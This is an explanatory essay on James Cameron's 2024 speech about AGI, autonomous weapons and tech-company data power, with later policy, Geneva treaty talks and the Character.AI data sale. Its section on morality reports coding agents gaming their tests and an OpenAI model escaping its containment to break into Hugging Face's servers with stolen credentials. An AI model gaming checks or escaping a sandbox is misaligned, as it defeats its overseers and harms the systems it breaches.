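# James Cameron's 2024 speech on AGI, tech companies and AI weapons

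## The speech and its setting

On 23 October 2024 the film director James Cameron addressed the AI+ Robotics Summit in Washington, D.C., in a video message of about 17 minutes. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, held the conference on robotics and national policy. Cameron made *The Terminator* (1984), in which a military computer tries to wipe out humanity, and he told the summit that the real prospect had become more frightening than the film. He said that armies might give machines the authority to kill, and that somebody would soon attach artificial general intelligence (AGI) to a weapon. He expected AGI to come from technology companies that already hold everyone's personal data, without a vote by the people who would have to live with it.

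AGI means AI that can reason and learn across most tasks at least as well as a human. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. Cameron often uses the terms interchangeably. In a passage on technology companies, quoted in Donald Kendal's Blaze Media opinion column *'The Terminator' creator warns*, he describes the AGI that a company builds as "a superintelligent entity that follows the goals of a corporation". SCSP's (2026) caption to a clip from the speech likewise goes straight from the arrival of AGI to "a consciousness smarter and faster than any human". The difference matters for weapons because people could in principle check the reasoning of a machine that matches a human officer, but might be unable to follow the reasoning of one that outthinks every officer.

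The word "consciousness" adds an idea that neither definition needs. An AI might plan a campaign better than any general and have no experiences at all. Cameron tends not to distinguish intelligence from consciousness, but most of what he says about danger would still apply if the machine felt nothing.

Alignment, the other technical term in the speech, means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. In December 2025, Cameron said on the actor Michael Biehn's podcast that a superintelligence would not betray people so long as it was "aligned with human good", as Tamasco (2026) reported for Fox News. His idea of alignment is narrower than the usual one, under which engineers could fairly call a system aligned with its owner if it did exactly what the company that built it intended, even while it harmed everybody else.

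### What Cameron said, and how it survives

Cameron began with the good he expects from AI and robotics in art and exploration. He then discussed the drones used in the war in Ukraine, which people still operate remotely, and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. He moved from machines with "kill authority" to AGI, discussing how soon a military would arm it and how difficult it would be to give it a morality when people do not share one. On this point he cited Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, rules from science fiction that forbid a robot to harm a human being. He then turned to technology companies and warned that businesses built on collecting personal data could become a means of controlling a population. He closed by saying that he was "bullish on AI" but "not so keen on AGI".

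That last line makes sense only if "AI" and "AGI" mean different things. Cameron seems to have used "AI" to mean tools that a film studio or a research vessel might use, with a person deciding what they are for. He objected to a general intelligence that could pursue goals by itself.

SCSP posted the summit's sessions on its YouTube channel, including a separate video of Cameron's message. Widescreen Review's *James Cameron Special Video Message At The SCSP AI_Robotics Summit* (2024) and Wolters's *James Cameron* (2024) both shared the link four days after the event, and the latter included SCSP's short description of the summit. No full transcript seems to have appeared, so the sources for what Cameron said are the recording, the sentences journalists quoted, and a couple of summaries by people who had listened to it.

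The fullest summary is Poole's *The Father of the Terminator Speaks Out* (2024), a blog post published two days after the speech. It quotes the closing line and a few other sentences, including the remark that AGI "will be good to the extent that we are good". Much of the rest mixes paraphrase with Poole's own reflections, and a rhetorical question about machines deciding who lives and who dies could be Cameron's or Poole's. AI for HR Hub's *James Cameron's Warning*, a newsletter item, gives the length as 15 minutes and has more on machine consciousness and who would own AGI, but it doesn't quote Cameron directly. The two accounts agree on his main points: his hopes for art and exploration, his alarm at weapons that kill without a human decision, and his unease about the owners of AGI. Together they are good evidence for the substance of the speech but weak evidence for its wording.

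Reporters sometimes quote the same sentence in different words, so the press versions also need some care. Some accounts date the speech to September 2024, the month Cameron joined the board of an AI company.

### SCSP and the summit

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, launched SCSP on 5 October 2021 and became its chair. He said in the launch announcement, SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021), that it would recommend ways to strengthen America's long-term competitiveness as AI and other new technologies reshaped security, the economy and society. Four people joined him on its bipartisan board: Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense; Michèle Flournoy, a former undersecretary of defense; Nadia Schadlow, a former deputy national security adviser; and Mac Thornberry, a former chair of the House Armed Services Committee.

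SCSP was modeled on the Special Studies Project, a Cold War effort that Nelson Rockefeller started in 1956 to work out a national strategy for the United States. Henry Kissinger, who led that project, later urged Schmidt and his colleagues to do something similar for AI, according to *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*, which SCSP's chief executive and co-founder submitted to a Senate forum on AI. SCSP also continued the work of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created. Schmidt had chaired the commission, and Bajraktari had been its executive director.

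Bajraktari's statement gives a fair idea of how SCSP thinks. It centres on "innovation power", the ability to invent, adopt and integrate new technologies, and on Bajraktari's fear that the United States will lose its lead to China. Bajraktari asked Congress for $32 billion for AI research outside defence, more visas for skilled workers, and a technology council in the White House. SCSP did not oppose rules for AI, but it approached them with the aim of keeping the United States ahead. Bajraktari wanted regulators to concentrate on the uses of AI that have large consequences for society, good or bad, because they could never examine every model.

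Schmidt was Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011 and later its executive chairman and technical adviser, according to SCSP's staff page. Cameron warned about tech giants at an event held by an organisation whose chair had once led one. SCSP published the speech and was still releasing clips from it in June 2026.

The summit was the second in a series on AI combined with other technologies. SCSP wanted it to set out a national strategy for leadership in AI-enabled robotics: robots that use AI to perceive, plan and learn rather than repeat fixed movements as older machines do. The organisers brought in people from industry, academia and government to show where the technology was heading and discuss policy.

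A week later Abby Kukura, SCSP's director for future technology platforms, drew ten lessons from the sessions. In *Memo to the President*, she wrote about factories, simulated training data for robots, tax credits, job training and a robotics "moonshot". The competitor throughout was China, which had installed more industrial robots in the previous year than the rest of the world combined. She did not mention Cameron or AGI in the ten lessons, and she mentioned ethics only in general terms, at the start and the end.

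The memo and the speech overlap only on the drones used in Ukraine, which they treat very differently. Kukura observed that unmanned ground and air vehicles were advancing fast there and worried that the US military might not be present to learn from them. Cameron saw the same drones as an early step toward machines that choose whom to kill. Both could be right, since a country that learns quickly from Ukraine's drones may gain an advantage over its rivals and, in doing so, bring autonomous weapons closer. Cameron went on to describe roughly this bind to people whose work is to keep the United States ahead.

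### Cameron, Skynet and Stability AI

Cameron was born in Canada in 1954 and began as a special-effects man and art director for Roger Corman's company New World, according to *Cameron, James* in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. *The Terminator*, his second film as a director, was a low-budget success. In the film, a military computer network called Skynet becomes self-aware, sees humanity as a threat, and sends cyborgs back in time to kill the people who resist it.

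The second film in the series tells how this came about, and *James Cameron tried to warn us*, an Associated Press article (Kellman and Bahr, 2026), retells the sequence. Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, and humans no longer take part in decisions about strategic defence. The system learns at a geometric rate and becomes aware of itself on 29 August. It then attacks Russia to provoke a counterstrike on the United States, and three billion people die.

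Skynet, a military system, can cause the catastrophe in *The Terminator* only because somebody first chose to take people out of the decision. In his 2024 speech, Cameron kept the idea that the catastrophe depends on a human choice, but he now expected the dangerous system to come from a company instead of the military.

Soldiers and officials knew the Terminator reference well. Kellman and Bahr recall that in 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of "the Terminator conundrum", the problem of technology that can make and carry out life-or-death decisions before people have agreed on the law to govern it. A defence audience in Washington thus had a name from Cameron's own film for one of the problems he raised.

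Cameron has spent much of his career building technology, though he has no record as an AI researcher. He worked with computer-generated imagery from its early days in feature films and helped to develop modern 3D filmmaking. He also co-designed the submersible *Deepsea Challenger*, in which he dived alone to the deepest point of the ocean in 2012. These details come from Stability AI (2024), the company's announcement that Cameron had joined its board of directors. It was published on 24 September 2024, a month before the speech. Stability AI makes generative AI, software that produces new images, video or sound from patterns in its training material, and is best known for the image model Stable Diffusion. In the announcement, Cameron called the meeting of generative AI and computer-generated imagery "the next wave". Commentators later cited the appointment when criticizing his warnings.

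In June 2024 Stability AI (2024) named Schmidt, the chair of SCSP, among the investors in a new funding round. Cameron had joined the company's board by the time he spoke, and he was still a director in August 2026, when Stability AI (2026) listed both men as individual investors.

Cameron was warning publicly about AI before he took the board seat. In 2023, during the Hollywood writers' and actors' strikes, he gave an interview to the Canadian broadcaster CTV in Ottawa, where he was opening an exhibition about his deep-sea exploration. The interviewer, Vassy Kapelos, asked about recent warnings from leading AI scientists. Cameron said he shared their concern and added, as CTV News' *'I warned you guys in 1984,' 'Terminator' filmmaker James Cameron says* reported, "I warned you guys in 1984, and you didn't listen." The usual story is that the idea for *The Terminator* came to him in a fever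 dream. Kellman and Bahr doubt that he meant the film as a warning when he wrote it, so his remark is better evidence of how he later saw it than of his original intent.

He was also sceptical about AI as a writer. He thought a "disembodied mind" that reworked what people had said about love or mortality would not move an audience, though he allowed that if an AI screenplay won an Oscar in twenty years' time, everyone would have to take it seriously. His doubt was about scripts, so it did not conflict with the enthusiasm about AI images that he expressed on joining Stability AI.

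Cameron had also raised other themes of the 2024 speech with CTV a year earlier. He wanted people to ask who was developing AI and for what purpose. He said a developer working for profit was "teaching greed", and one working for defence was "teaching paranoia". Defence troubled him more. "I think the weaponization of AI is the biggest danger," he said. He expected something like a nuclear arms race, in which each side builds the technology because it is sure that the other side will. He imagined computers fighting a whole battle too fast for humans to intervene, with nobody able to de-escalate. At the 2024 summit he extended the arms race argument to AGI. In SCSP's paraphrase, he said that once an adversary had attached AGI to a weapon system, it would take "about ten minutes" for others to follow.

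## AI weapons, AGI and the question of whose morality

The ten-minute remark ended an argument that Cameron began with weapons already in use. He observed that soldiers in Ukraine fly drones by remote control, some of them military aircraft and others little more than consumer models. These drones keep a human in the loop, so a person must approve each use of force. Cameron expected armies to adopt machines with "kill authority", which would attack without that approval.

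Poole's blog summary has the fullest account of what Cameron thought would follow. An army spreads the moral burden of killing along its chain of command. The soldier who fires can rely on orders and the reasons given for them, and the superiors share the burden without having fired. A robot can't carry any of it, so when a robot kills, the burden may rest on nobody. A country could refuse to build such a machine for that reason, but Cameron thought that some adversaries would have fewer scruples and would build one first. More careful countries would then be at a disadvantage, and he suggested that they might give up some of their own principles to keep pace. AI for HR Hub also recalls him mentioning leaders who might exploit AI for harmful ends.

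He expected the same thing to happen with AGI, only faster. The ten-minute estimate in SCSP's paraphrase was surely a figure of speech, since no army could connect a new AGI to its weapons and test it in that time. The estimate also covers only how fast other countries would react, not when the first would act. If it were literally true, those other countries would already have the AGI and have fitted their weapons to take orders from it. They would then have been racing before the adversary moved, so "they did it first" would be a poor excuse for arming theirs.

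### From remote control to kill authority

Cameron's description of Ukraine's drones is largely accurate. An interviewee in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* says the Ukrainian military estimates that it carries out about 80% of its strikes with drones. The headline also supports Cameron's view that people still control them.

That arrangement is harder to maintain when the enemy jams the radio link to a remotely piloted drone, because the pilot can no longer steer it. One remedy is to let software on the drone fly the final approach. The UN Secretary-General's June 2025 report on military AI lists this among the documented uses of AI in war, according to a summary by UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe. If the pilot has already picked the target, the drone isn't a fully autonomous weapon. But the pilot now has to decide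 earlier, and can't call off the strike if a civilian walks up to the target in the last few seconds.

An army that would much rather keep its pilots in control will still want drones that reach their targets, so better jamming gives it a reason to hand a bit more of the flight to software. Cameron's argument, as the summaries give it, depends on a ruthless adversary, but jamming could lead armies to give software the authority to kill even without one.

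It is hard to tell how widely armies have already used autonomous weapons. Campaigners say armies have tested or used them in Ukraine and Gaza, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The activists in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) make the more limited claim that forces in conflict zones have deployed armed drones that can strike targets independently, but only in select instances. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that it was "only a matter of time" before drones attacked people with no human involved, so he evidently didn't think this had become normal by then.

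There are also many possible arrangements between keeping a human in the loop and giving AI kill authority. In early 2021 Israel launched Gospel, an AI tool that suggests targets for strikes. It also developed Lavender, which ranks people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants, an intelligence officer who had used the systems told the Associated Press. Kellman and Bahr report that, according to the Israeli military, its analysts examine the suggested targets independently, together with high-ranking officers. By that account people make every decision, but an analyst who receives a name with a high score begins with a suggestion that the person is a militant, and the Secretary-General's report raised the concern that people would defer too much to such recommendations. Cameron treated the loss of human control as a single step, but an army could lose most of that control while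 a person still approved every strike.

Autonomous weapons predate AI, so militaries already have some experience deciding what to leave to a machine. A researcher at CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, operated the Tomahawk missile and the Aegis missile-defence system at age 26, and described them as among the most autonomous weapons the US military had at the time.

International law holds states and individuals responsible for what their weapons do, so it is too strong, as a statement about law, to say that nobody would bear the burden. Somebody will still have chosen to send the weapon, although the Secretary-General's report warned that AI may "obfuscate the linearity of this process", making it harder to trace a death back to a decision. The CSET researcher was more worried that this responsibility could mean little. Putting a human in the loop tells us whom to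 blame, but this is accountability only "in the thin sense" if nobody prepared the person for the decision. An army could meet Cameron's objection by naming an officer to take the blame, but if the officer had no real say, this would not change who was killed.

### Who goes first

American policy doesn't rule out the machines that Cameron feared. Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in 2012, used the usual definition of autonomous weapons as those that can select and engage targets on their own. The definition also covers weapons that a person supervises, and it doesn't by itself forbid any. In a talk that the University of Oxford released as a podcast, the speaker pointed out that the definition leaves much open, including the circumstances in which a weapon may select and engage targets and for how long.

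According to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarizes a report in The Guardian, by November 2026 the United States largely wanted each state to set its own controls in line with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. The Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command the month before.

Diplomats had a chance to slow the race that November, when the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva. The convention deals with particular kinds of weapon in separate protocols, and many states wanted a new one for autonomous weapons. In October 2023, a year before Cameron spoke, the head of the International Committee of the Red Cross and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had jointly called for specific prohibitions and restrictions, according to Scientific American's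 *We Cannot Cede Control of Weapons to Artificial Intelligence*. In October 2026, a group of 50 states led by Ireland proposed 25 days of negotiations over the following year to produce a draft protocol.

The convention works by consensus, so any country can block a decision. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, and delegates had to continue informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed during the final night. A clear majority had earlier backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. At around two on Saturday morning, the draft no longer promised a treaty but still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half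 past three, the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and his account is angry. But Stanciuc and ABC News also report that the outcome was two more years of discussion and no commitment to binding rules. A group of government experts will report back in 2028.

Cameron's sequence of events requires an adversary to move first while better-behaved countries hold back. In Geneva, the United States and Russia resisted binding rules in the same week. According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted them too. Military powers seem to be keeping their options open before any adversary acts, perhaps because they fear that one might. This makes Cameron's conclusion more plausible, even though it contradicts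 his sequence.

His prediction that everyone else would follow fits those powers better than it fits countries in general, since the Red Cross counted more than 70 states in favour of starting negotiations. Those states would find it difficult to prevent a race through a treaty made by consensus, because all 128 countries would have to agree and a race needs only two.

### Speed and the human in the loop

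Cameron's best-known argument about speed comes mostly from other interviews. In the 2023 CTV interview, quoted in My Modern Met's *‘Terminator’ Director James Cameron Playfully Reminds Us That He Warned Us*, he imagined computers fighting "at a speed humans can no longer intercede". In SCSP's paraphrase of the 2024 speech, he worried about weapons controlled by a mind faster than any human's. Poole reports that he remarked on how quickly AI was improving, rather than on how fast it could fight.

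Cameron returned to the subject of AI weapons in an August 2025 interview with Rolling Stone, ten months after the speech. GamesRadar+'s *James Cameron thinks AI "superintelligence" is one of three "existential threats"* quotes him on the danger of combining AI with weapons, including nuclear ones. "The decision windows are so fast," he said, that it would take a superintelligence to process what was happening.

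In September 2025, Guterres warned that AI-enabled cyberattacks could disrupt or destroy critical infrastructure "in minutes", UNRIC reports. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack will bring down a country's power grid in five minutes, and that a military AI needs one minute to detect it and recommend a strike on the building it seems to come from. The officer who must approve the strike has four minutes left to find out whether the attack is real and who is behind it. In that time the officer must also apply the law of war, judging whether the strike is militarily necessary, whether it distinguishes military targets from civilians, and whether the harm to civilians would be out of proportion to the military gain. Only the AI has had time to go through the evidence. The officer will probably accept its recommendation rather than risk losing the grid, so although a human is still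 in the loop, the approval is a formality.

If both sides have such systems, the speed of each machine's response determines how quickly the other must respond. The UN's disarmament office has warned of "flash wars", in which algorithms escalate a crisis before people can intervene. Air defences are a difficult case because they are meant to save lives and have little time to do it. UNRIC notes that several governments have announced AI-driven systems that detect, track and intercept threats autonomously, and that these could cause unintended escalation when they face other machines.

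The CSET researcher thinks the phrase "machine speed" can mislead, because a military decision has many parts and AI need not speed up all of them. An AI that answered yes or no to the legal questions about a target would be highly problematic, but one that searched for the relevant evidence faster could leave the soldier as much time as before to think about it, or more. This is a good answer when an army chooses when to strike, but an incoming missile or a failing grid may leave too little time for the soldier to benefit from all the time AI saves.

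AI could also help forces to spare civilians. UNRIC cites a July 2025 report by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, which suggested that decision-support tools could help commanders consider civilian harm when planning attacks, and that better analysis of surveillance data could reveal violations sooner. The CSET researcher argued that AI could help because people in war are sometimes tired, scared or angry, and staff officers often make plans with little information and little time. A single AI might sway everybody by sounding objective, so the researcher would prefer ten or more, each producing scenarios that challenge the officers' assumptions.

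These proposals describe what AI could do, and evidence from a war would count for more. The researcher also makes them conditional on training, certification, regular exercises and engineers working inside military units, and argues that a state unwilling to pay for all this "has already delegated the decision to the machine", whatever its written policy. Even so, the proposals are a serious reply to Cameron, because the alternative for an army may be tired people working without AI's help.

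By 2025 Cameron doubted that keeping a human in the loop would be enough. He told Rolling Stone that people are fallible and that their mistakes had brought the world close to nuclear war before. He wondered whether superintelligence might be "the answer", though he stressed that he wasn't predicting it. This goes further than anything in the accounts of his 2024 speech, where the danger came from taking people out of the loop.

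### Whose morality?

Cameron questioned the usual reassurance that an AGI's makers will teach it to be good, much as parents teach a child. In SCSP's paraphrase, this reassurance starts to look fragile once the AGI is smarter and faster than its makers and controls weapons. Cameron also asked whose idea of good the makers would use.

Asimov's First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The other two laws require it to obey orders and protect itself, but only as far as the First Law allows. According to Poole, Cameron objected that people break these rules every day and justify the exceptions by appealing to justice, war or security. A weapon that obeyed the First Law would not fire at anyone, so an army would have to add exceptions, which would mean deciding whom a machine may kill.

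The objection works well against Asimov's laws as a rule for weapons but less well as a general argument, because a machine needn't break a rule just because people do. Drivers often exceed the speed limit, but engineers can still build a car that keeps to it. Cameron nevertheless concluded that AGI would be "a mirror of us", good as far as we are good and "evil to the extent that we are evil".

Cameron restated the argument in December 2025 on Michael Biehn's podcast, as Tamasco reported for Fox News, this time focusing almost entirely on human disagreement about morality. He said the problem with aligning a superintelligence with human good is that people can't agree on what is best for human beings. Religions and political systems have different moral codes, he said, and "everybody's morality is different". He described guardrails as an attempt to impose morality on a conscious system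 that is smarter than us and looks to us as its parents.

But people have to choose the values an AI system should follow, and engineers have to make the system follow them. Solving one of these problems would not solve the other. Even if all of humanity agreed on a moral code, engineers would still have to work out how to train a machine to follow it. And if they could make a machine follow any code, someone would still have to choose the code, and that person might be a dictator.

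States with very different religions and politics have already agreed on some values for war. They have accepted the law of armed conflict, which requires armies to distinguish civilians from fighters and avoid disproportionate harm. Even the weak text from Geneva places the future instrument under that law. The law leaves some questions open, since two honest officers can disagree about how many civilian deaths would be disproportionate. But countries can agree that a weapon mustn't target a school full of children without sharing a whole morality, so a first set of rules requires less agreement than Cameron asked for.

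The other problem shows up in much more ordinary tasks. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, sometimes game the tests meant to check their work. In a more serious case that came to light in July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, as Kellman and Bahr report.

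OpenAI presumably didn't want this, and its staff presumably mostly agree that breaking into another company's servers is wrong. The model did it anyway, so agreement about values wasn't enough to prevent it. The break-in also fits poorly with the mirror comparison. Poole ties AGI's morality to the people who build it, but this model acted in ways its makers hadn't anticipated.

Cameron could correctly reply that people break into computers too. But people can be good or bad, so calling AGI a mirror of humanity gives little guidance about what it will be like. We also can't predict from one break-in how an AGI would behave with a weapon.

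The mirror also fits badly with Cameron's later description of AGI, in his remarks on technology companies, as an "alien species". An alien, unlike a reflection, might want things that no human ever wanted. He could have meant that AGI would take its values from people but think in ways they couldn't follow, in which case both images might hold. The two images still call for different precautions. If AGI is a mirror, it matters most that decent people build it and choose its values well. That may not be enough if AGI is an alien, because its builders could still end up with a weapon they don't understand.

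## AGI from tech companies that hold personal data

Cameron expected AGI to come from "one of the tech giants" rather than a government, and to be subject to "the goals and rules of a corporation". It would know people's communications, beliefs and whereabouts. He said surveillance capitalism could "toggle pretty quickly" into digital totalitarianism, by which he meant total control of a population through its data.

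Each of these claims could be true without the others. A company with little personal data might build AGI first, and a government might use a company's data, without AGI, to control people.

### Who is building it

The evidence so far supports Cameron's prediction that AGI will come from a tech company rather than a government programme. The strongest public models in late 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and no government programme has produced a rival.

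Only Google closely fits Cameron's description, since it grew rich by selling advertising and has spent more than 25 years learning what people search for. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research lab, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Both companies earn most of their money from subscriptions and businesses that pay to use their models.

The tech giants have nevertheless paid for much of the work. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment, of which $50 billion came from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia, which makes AI chips, and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Microsoft had invested earlier, and *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) puts its share of OpenAI at 27%, though that figure probably predates the new money. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its filings projected that Amazon would own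 14.7% and Google 13.7%. Amazon could have raised its share to 23.8% by converting the rest of its loans into stock, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026).

These stakes don't give the tech companies control. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic generally carry no votes, and a company called Founder LLC was to hold 50.1% of the voting power. At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints the board. In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, Siegler (2026) suspects that the tech giants stay below a controlling share only because taking one would raise red flags.

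Amazon and Google can also put pressure on a laboratory without shareholder votes. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* that the two companies rent Anthropic its chips, resell its models and sell AI that competes with it. A laboratory that lost its chips could not train its next model. But a stake in Anthropic doesn't by itself give Anthropic anyone's Gmail messages, so these investments are weak evidence for Cameron's claim about data.

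Lichtenberg values the two stakes at over $300 billion, which implies that Anthropic is worth more than $1 trillion. The laboratories could therefore become tech giants themselves, which would fulfill Cameron's prediction in a way he may not have had in mind.

### Whose goals it would serve

Cameron assumed that a company could make its AGI follow the company's goals. Companies may have less control than he assumed, since the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's servers was presumably not following OpenAI's goals. An AGI that ignored its owner would be a bigger problem than the owner's greed.

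If the assumption holds, the company's aims matter a great deal. *The Father of the Terminator Speaks Out* reports that Cameron contrasted tech giants, which pursue profit, with governments, which at least in theory answer to the public. Anthropic and OpenAI would object that they are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) registers Anthropic's share sale under the name "Anthropic, PBC". Under Delaware law, however, only shareholders with large enough holdings can sue directors for neglecting that purpose, so everyone else has to rely on the company's own view of what is good for them.

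Cameron said that even at best, the tech giants would become "self-appointed arbiters of human good", which he compared to the fox guarding the hen house. His point was roughly that a company has a conflict of interest when it decides whether its own AI is safe enough to sell, much as a fox profits from the losses it is supposed to prevent. The comparison doesn't require the company to be malicious, but it leaves out any other guard, such as a court or a regulator.

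### Surveillance capitalism

Cameron borrowed the term "surveillance capitalism" from Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist at Harvard Business School, who set out the idea at length in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). A search engine has to record a query to answer it, and it can use the record to improve later answers. In the early 2000s Google found that its records held more data than it needed for this, and that the extra data helped predict which advertisements a person would click. Zuboff calls the extra data "behavioral surplus". Companies turn it into predictions of what people will do and sell those predictions, mostly to advertisers. A prediction is worth more when it comes true, so the companies also have a reason to nudge people towards doing what they predicted.

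Some press reports of the speech explained the term as collecting consumer data and selling it for profit. Google would hardly count under that definition, because it mostly keeps the data and sells advertisers access to the people most likely to respond. This affects Cameron's argument because a company that keeps its data becomes more powerful as it collects more, while one that sells its data passes some of that power to the buyers.

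The writer and activist Cory Doctorow agrees that big technology companies do harm but doubts that they do it by controlling minds. In a talk to the Oxford Internet Institute, *What Big Tech does to discourse* (2020), Doctorow said that people who claim to have a mind-control ray are fooling themselves or somebody else. The companies are good at finding people. Most of us buy a refrigerator only once or twice in our lives, so a billboard outside an airport reaches hardly anybody who wants one. An advertiser who can reach people who have just read refrigerator reviews might do hundreds of times better, and still sell to far fewer than 1% of them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2020), a digital-rights group that Doctorow advises, adds that the claim that targeting is irresistible began as the companies' own marketing.

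Doctorow sees monopoly as the problem. When four or five firms control an industry, they can easily agree on what to ask of governments, and they have the money to get it. Regulators then stop being reliable judges of the truth, and people who notice this become more willing to believe in conspiracies. Doctorow proposes blocking mergers, stopping firms from competing with the businesses that depend on their platforms, and letting people leave a service without losing touch with their friends on it. On this view, giving the companies competitors would do more than taking away their data.

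Chatbots can argue with people, which advertisements can't, so a talk from 2020 may not apply to them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 language models. The models changed people's minds, but tailoring the argument to the person added less than training the model to persuade or instructing it to use a better strategy. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. On this evidence, a company could build a persuasive AI without knowing much about the people it talks to. The models of late 2026 are much stronger and may make better use of personal data.

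Doctorow's point about finding people supports Cameron more than it might seem to. One of Doctorow's examples is a person who could be fired or imprisoned for their opinions, and who can use big platforms to find others who share them. The police could use the same platforms to find the whole group, and a government that wants to arrest its critics doesn't need to persuade them of anything.

### What people tell chatbots

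An AGI would have access to its maker's data about people only if the company trained it on that data or connected it to the databases. No single company holds everything that Cameron listed. For example, a phone company may know where its customers are but not what they believe.

Chatbots have brought the companies closer to Cameron's description, because people now tell chatbots things that a search engine would have had to infer. OpenAI and Google use consumers' chats to improve their models unless the user opts out, and in August 2025 Anthropic began asking consumers to choose whether to allow this. OpenAI started testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. It promised not to show conversations to advertisers, but it uses the topic of a conversation to help choose the advertisement, which is close to the business that Zuboff describes. Anthropic said the same month that it would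 keep advertising out of its chatbot, Claude.

Such promises depend partly on the company's survival. Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It then set about selling its assets, including the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. Some users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts with characters that posed as therapists. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) recounts that when consumer groups tested one of these "therapists", it told them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

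The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia filed an objection on 23 November, and the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) sets out their case. Each chat came with the user's profile, their IP address, which gives a rough location, and a risk score if Character.AI had flagged them. Under the proposed terms, the buyer could resell the data and wouldn't have to follow the old privacy policy or delete data when users asked. Yet Character.AI had told users in that policy, "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." The attorneys general also complained that Character.AI had told bidders, but not the court, about its safety failures and legal risks.

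Character.AI had named only one bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which was one day old when Character.AI chose its offer as the base bid. The bidder's contract named no investors. Character.AI later disclosed that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was behind Smirks and Pangs, and the judge then approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder, Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the deal depended on a court order to move the chats without asking users for further consent.

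Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said the new owner would keep the platform running and receive the chats so that people could keep using their accounts. The sale excludes the accounts and data of users under 18, which was one of the main demands of the attorneys general. Character.ai also says the buyer is committed to high privacy standards, but a stated commitment protects users less than a duty that a court can enforce. The judge was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

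The bid comes to about $1.50 for each US account, and that also pays for the brand, the apps and the AI models. So a buyer doesn't need to be a tech giant to get millions of intimate conversations. In his speech, Cameron described the danger of data making a powerful company more powerful, whereas Character.AI's user data became less safe because the company was failing. The sale does support him on one point, which is that data people gave under one set of rules can pass to an owner with different rules, without anyone having to collect anything new.

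### From data to digital totalitarianism

Zuboff distinguishes the power of these companies from totalitarian power. In her account, totalitarian states relied on violence and wanted to possess people's minds, while surveillance companies want to steer behaviour for profit and hardly care what anyone believes. Several things would have to change before the companies' power became totalitarian, and the accounts of Cameron's speech don't describe those changes.

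Somebody would have to combine data that rival companies now keep apart, and would also need a way to punish people. A company can close an account, which may be serious for someone who uses it for work, but to imprison anyone it would need a government's help or have to become something like a government itself. Judges, voters and journalists would also have to fail to stop it.

AI would make mass surveillance much easier. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 full-time employees and well over 100,000 informers to watch a population of about 16 million. An AI that could read everyone's messages would replace most of that workforce, including the people who might have refused an order. If companies have already collected the messages, this kind of surveillance could begin quickly.

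However, totalitarianism of this kind would most likely come about through a state. *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, an article on what it calls "postmodern totalitarianism", uses China's surveillance projects as its main example. China's government was authoritarian long before it had AI, so the technology strengthened control it already had. Democratic governments are also interested in company data. US intelligence agencies buy personal data on the open market, as the Office of the Director of National Intelligence acknowledged in a report released in 2023.

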